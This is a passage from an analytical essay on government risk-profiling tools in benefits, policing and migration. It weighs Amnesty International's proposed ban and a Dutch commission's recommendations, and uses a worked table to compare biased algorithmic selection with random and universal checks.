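Secrecy also works less well against organised fraud. A gang that can submit thousands of requests can vary the details and see which requests get through, whereas an honest claimant with one request learns nothing about how the agency selects. Where secrecy is justified, an agency can still show everything to an auditor in confidence, as DWP did with the monitor that examined its treatment of EU citizens. The public then has to trust the auditor, which is easier if they publish their tests and results.

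### Amnesty International's call for a ban

Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) argues that safeguards like these cannot make the tools acceptable. It calls for a ban on risk profiling in policing, migration and social security, even when a person makes the final decision. Amnesty uses "risk profiling" to mean assessing how likely people or groups are to break a rule. The ban would cover systems based on hand-written rules as well as machine learning, and forecasts about places as well as people.

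Its objection is that human review comes too late. By the time an official opens a flagged case, the agency has already treated one person as a suspect and left another alone. If that difference follows race or disability and has no good justification, it is discrimination under human rights law, whatever the official decides next. This seems right, and it means that even a perfect reviewer could not make a discriminatory selection lawful.

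Whether a selection is well justified is more disputed. Amnesty reviewed 133 academic publications and concluded that the tools cannot accurately predict fraud or crime, partly because agencies have no reliable record of who committed either. It adds that finding more fraud than random checks would is a shallow test of a tool, because the aim is to reduce fraud. It also cites European court rulings that saving money is not enough to justify unequal treatment.

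Amnesty cites the Dutch tax administration, which checked chronically ill people more often because it treated high healthcare costs as suspicious. The case shows how a proxy can cause harm, but ordinary tax audits are not among the three fields where Amnesty wants a ban. For other fields, it recommends safeguards, including impact assessments and public databases.

The Dutch state commission reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. It wants the government to replace its current data-driven profiling with random checks or checks on everybody, because it found that agencies often lack evidence that profiling works better. The Dutch government (2026) has put off its response until it answers the commission's final report. Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked parliament to call on the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. Amnesty reports that in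 2025 the Dutch police rejected their own scientific board's advice to stop developing tools that predict individuals' behaviour.

Amnesty's claim about accuracy is too sweeping. In the simulation using American tax audits, choosing returns by prediction recovered far more tax than choosing at random, and the Colorado trial suggests that a risk score can reduce harm to children. But neither study covers benefits, policing or migration. For British benefits, the main evidence is DWP's own comparison of its advances model with random selection, and the model's direct savings are small. Amnesty's case is therefore stronger in the fields where it wants a ban than its general statements about prediction suggest.

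### What would replace the tools

The best argument for keeping a regulated tool is that it can find the same number of violations while checking fewer people who complied. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases, 2,000 of them from a minority group, and 5% of the cases in each group are violations. Its tool flags 500 cases and finds 100 violations, but half of the 400 false flags fall on the minority.

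| Method | Checks | Violations found | Compliant minority members checked | Compliant majority members checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased tool | 500 | 100 | 200 (10.5%) | 200 (2.6%) |
| Random, same number of checks | 500 | 25 | 95 (5%) | 380 (5%) |
| Random, same number of violations | 2,000 | 100 | 380 (20%) | 1,520 (20%) |
| Everybody | 10,000 | 500 | 1,900 (100%) | 7,600 (100%) |

With the tool, compliant members of the minority are four times as likely to face a check as compliant members of the majority. Random selection with the same number of checks would halve the burden on the minority but find only a quarter as many violations. To find 100 violations this way, the agency would have to check nearly twice as many compliant minority members as it does with the biased tool.

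So a ban helps the people the tool singles out only if the agency accepts that it will catch fewer violators, or finds another way to prevent violations. Amnesty suggests other ways, such as simpler rules and better help for claimants, which would reduce honest mistakes without selecting anybody. A defender of this tool would still have to explain why it wrongly flags one group so much more often than the other when both break the rule equally often. The agency should try to fix that before it claims that it must choose between a biased tool and random selection.

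Checking everyone removes the problem of selection but is rarely practical for anything as thorough as a benefit review. At DWP's past cost per review, checking everyone on Universal Credit once would cost up to £2.6 billion. Automated checks such as DWP's bank notices are much cheaper per person, but they intrude on millions of people whom nobody suspects, and officials still have to decide which matches to pursue. Checking everyone also does not burden everyone equally, because any check is harder on a claimant who cannot easily find her documents.

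Leaving the choice to officials is the least attractive alternative if the aim is to avoid discrimination. In Allegheny County, screeners' decisions showed a racial gap before the county gave them an algorithmic tool, and the tool appears to have narrowed it. Officials' choices are also harder to audit, because officials seldom record whom they considered and passed over, whereas software can log every case it scores. Amnesty wants fraud investigations to rest on concrete evidence about the individual, so it would not simply hand the choice back to officials. In practice, some of that evidence would come from tip-offs, which have their own biases.

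The Dutch commission's fallback, if the government keeps profiling, is to require it to test for direct and indirect discrimination beforehand, show that there is none, and keep monitoring the results. This shifts the burden of proof from the people selected, who cannot see the pattern of selection, to the agency, which can. DWP's equality data are too sparse to test its advances model for race, sex or disability, so if Britain adopted the rule, DWP would have to collect better data or switch the model off.
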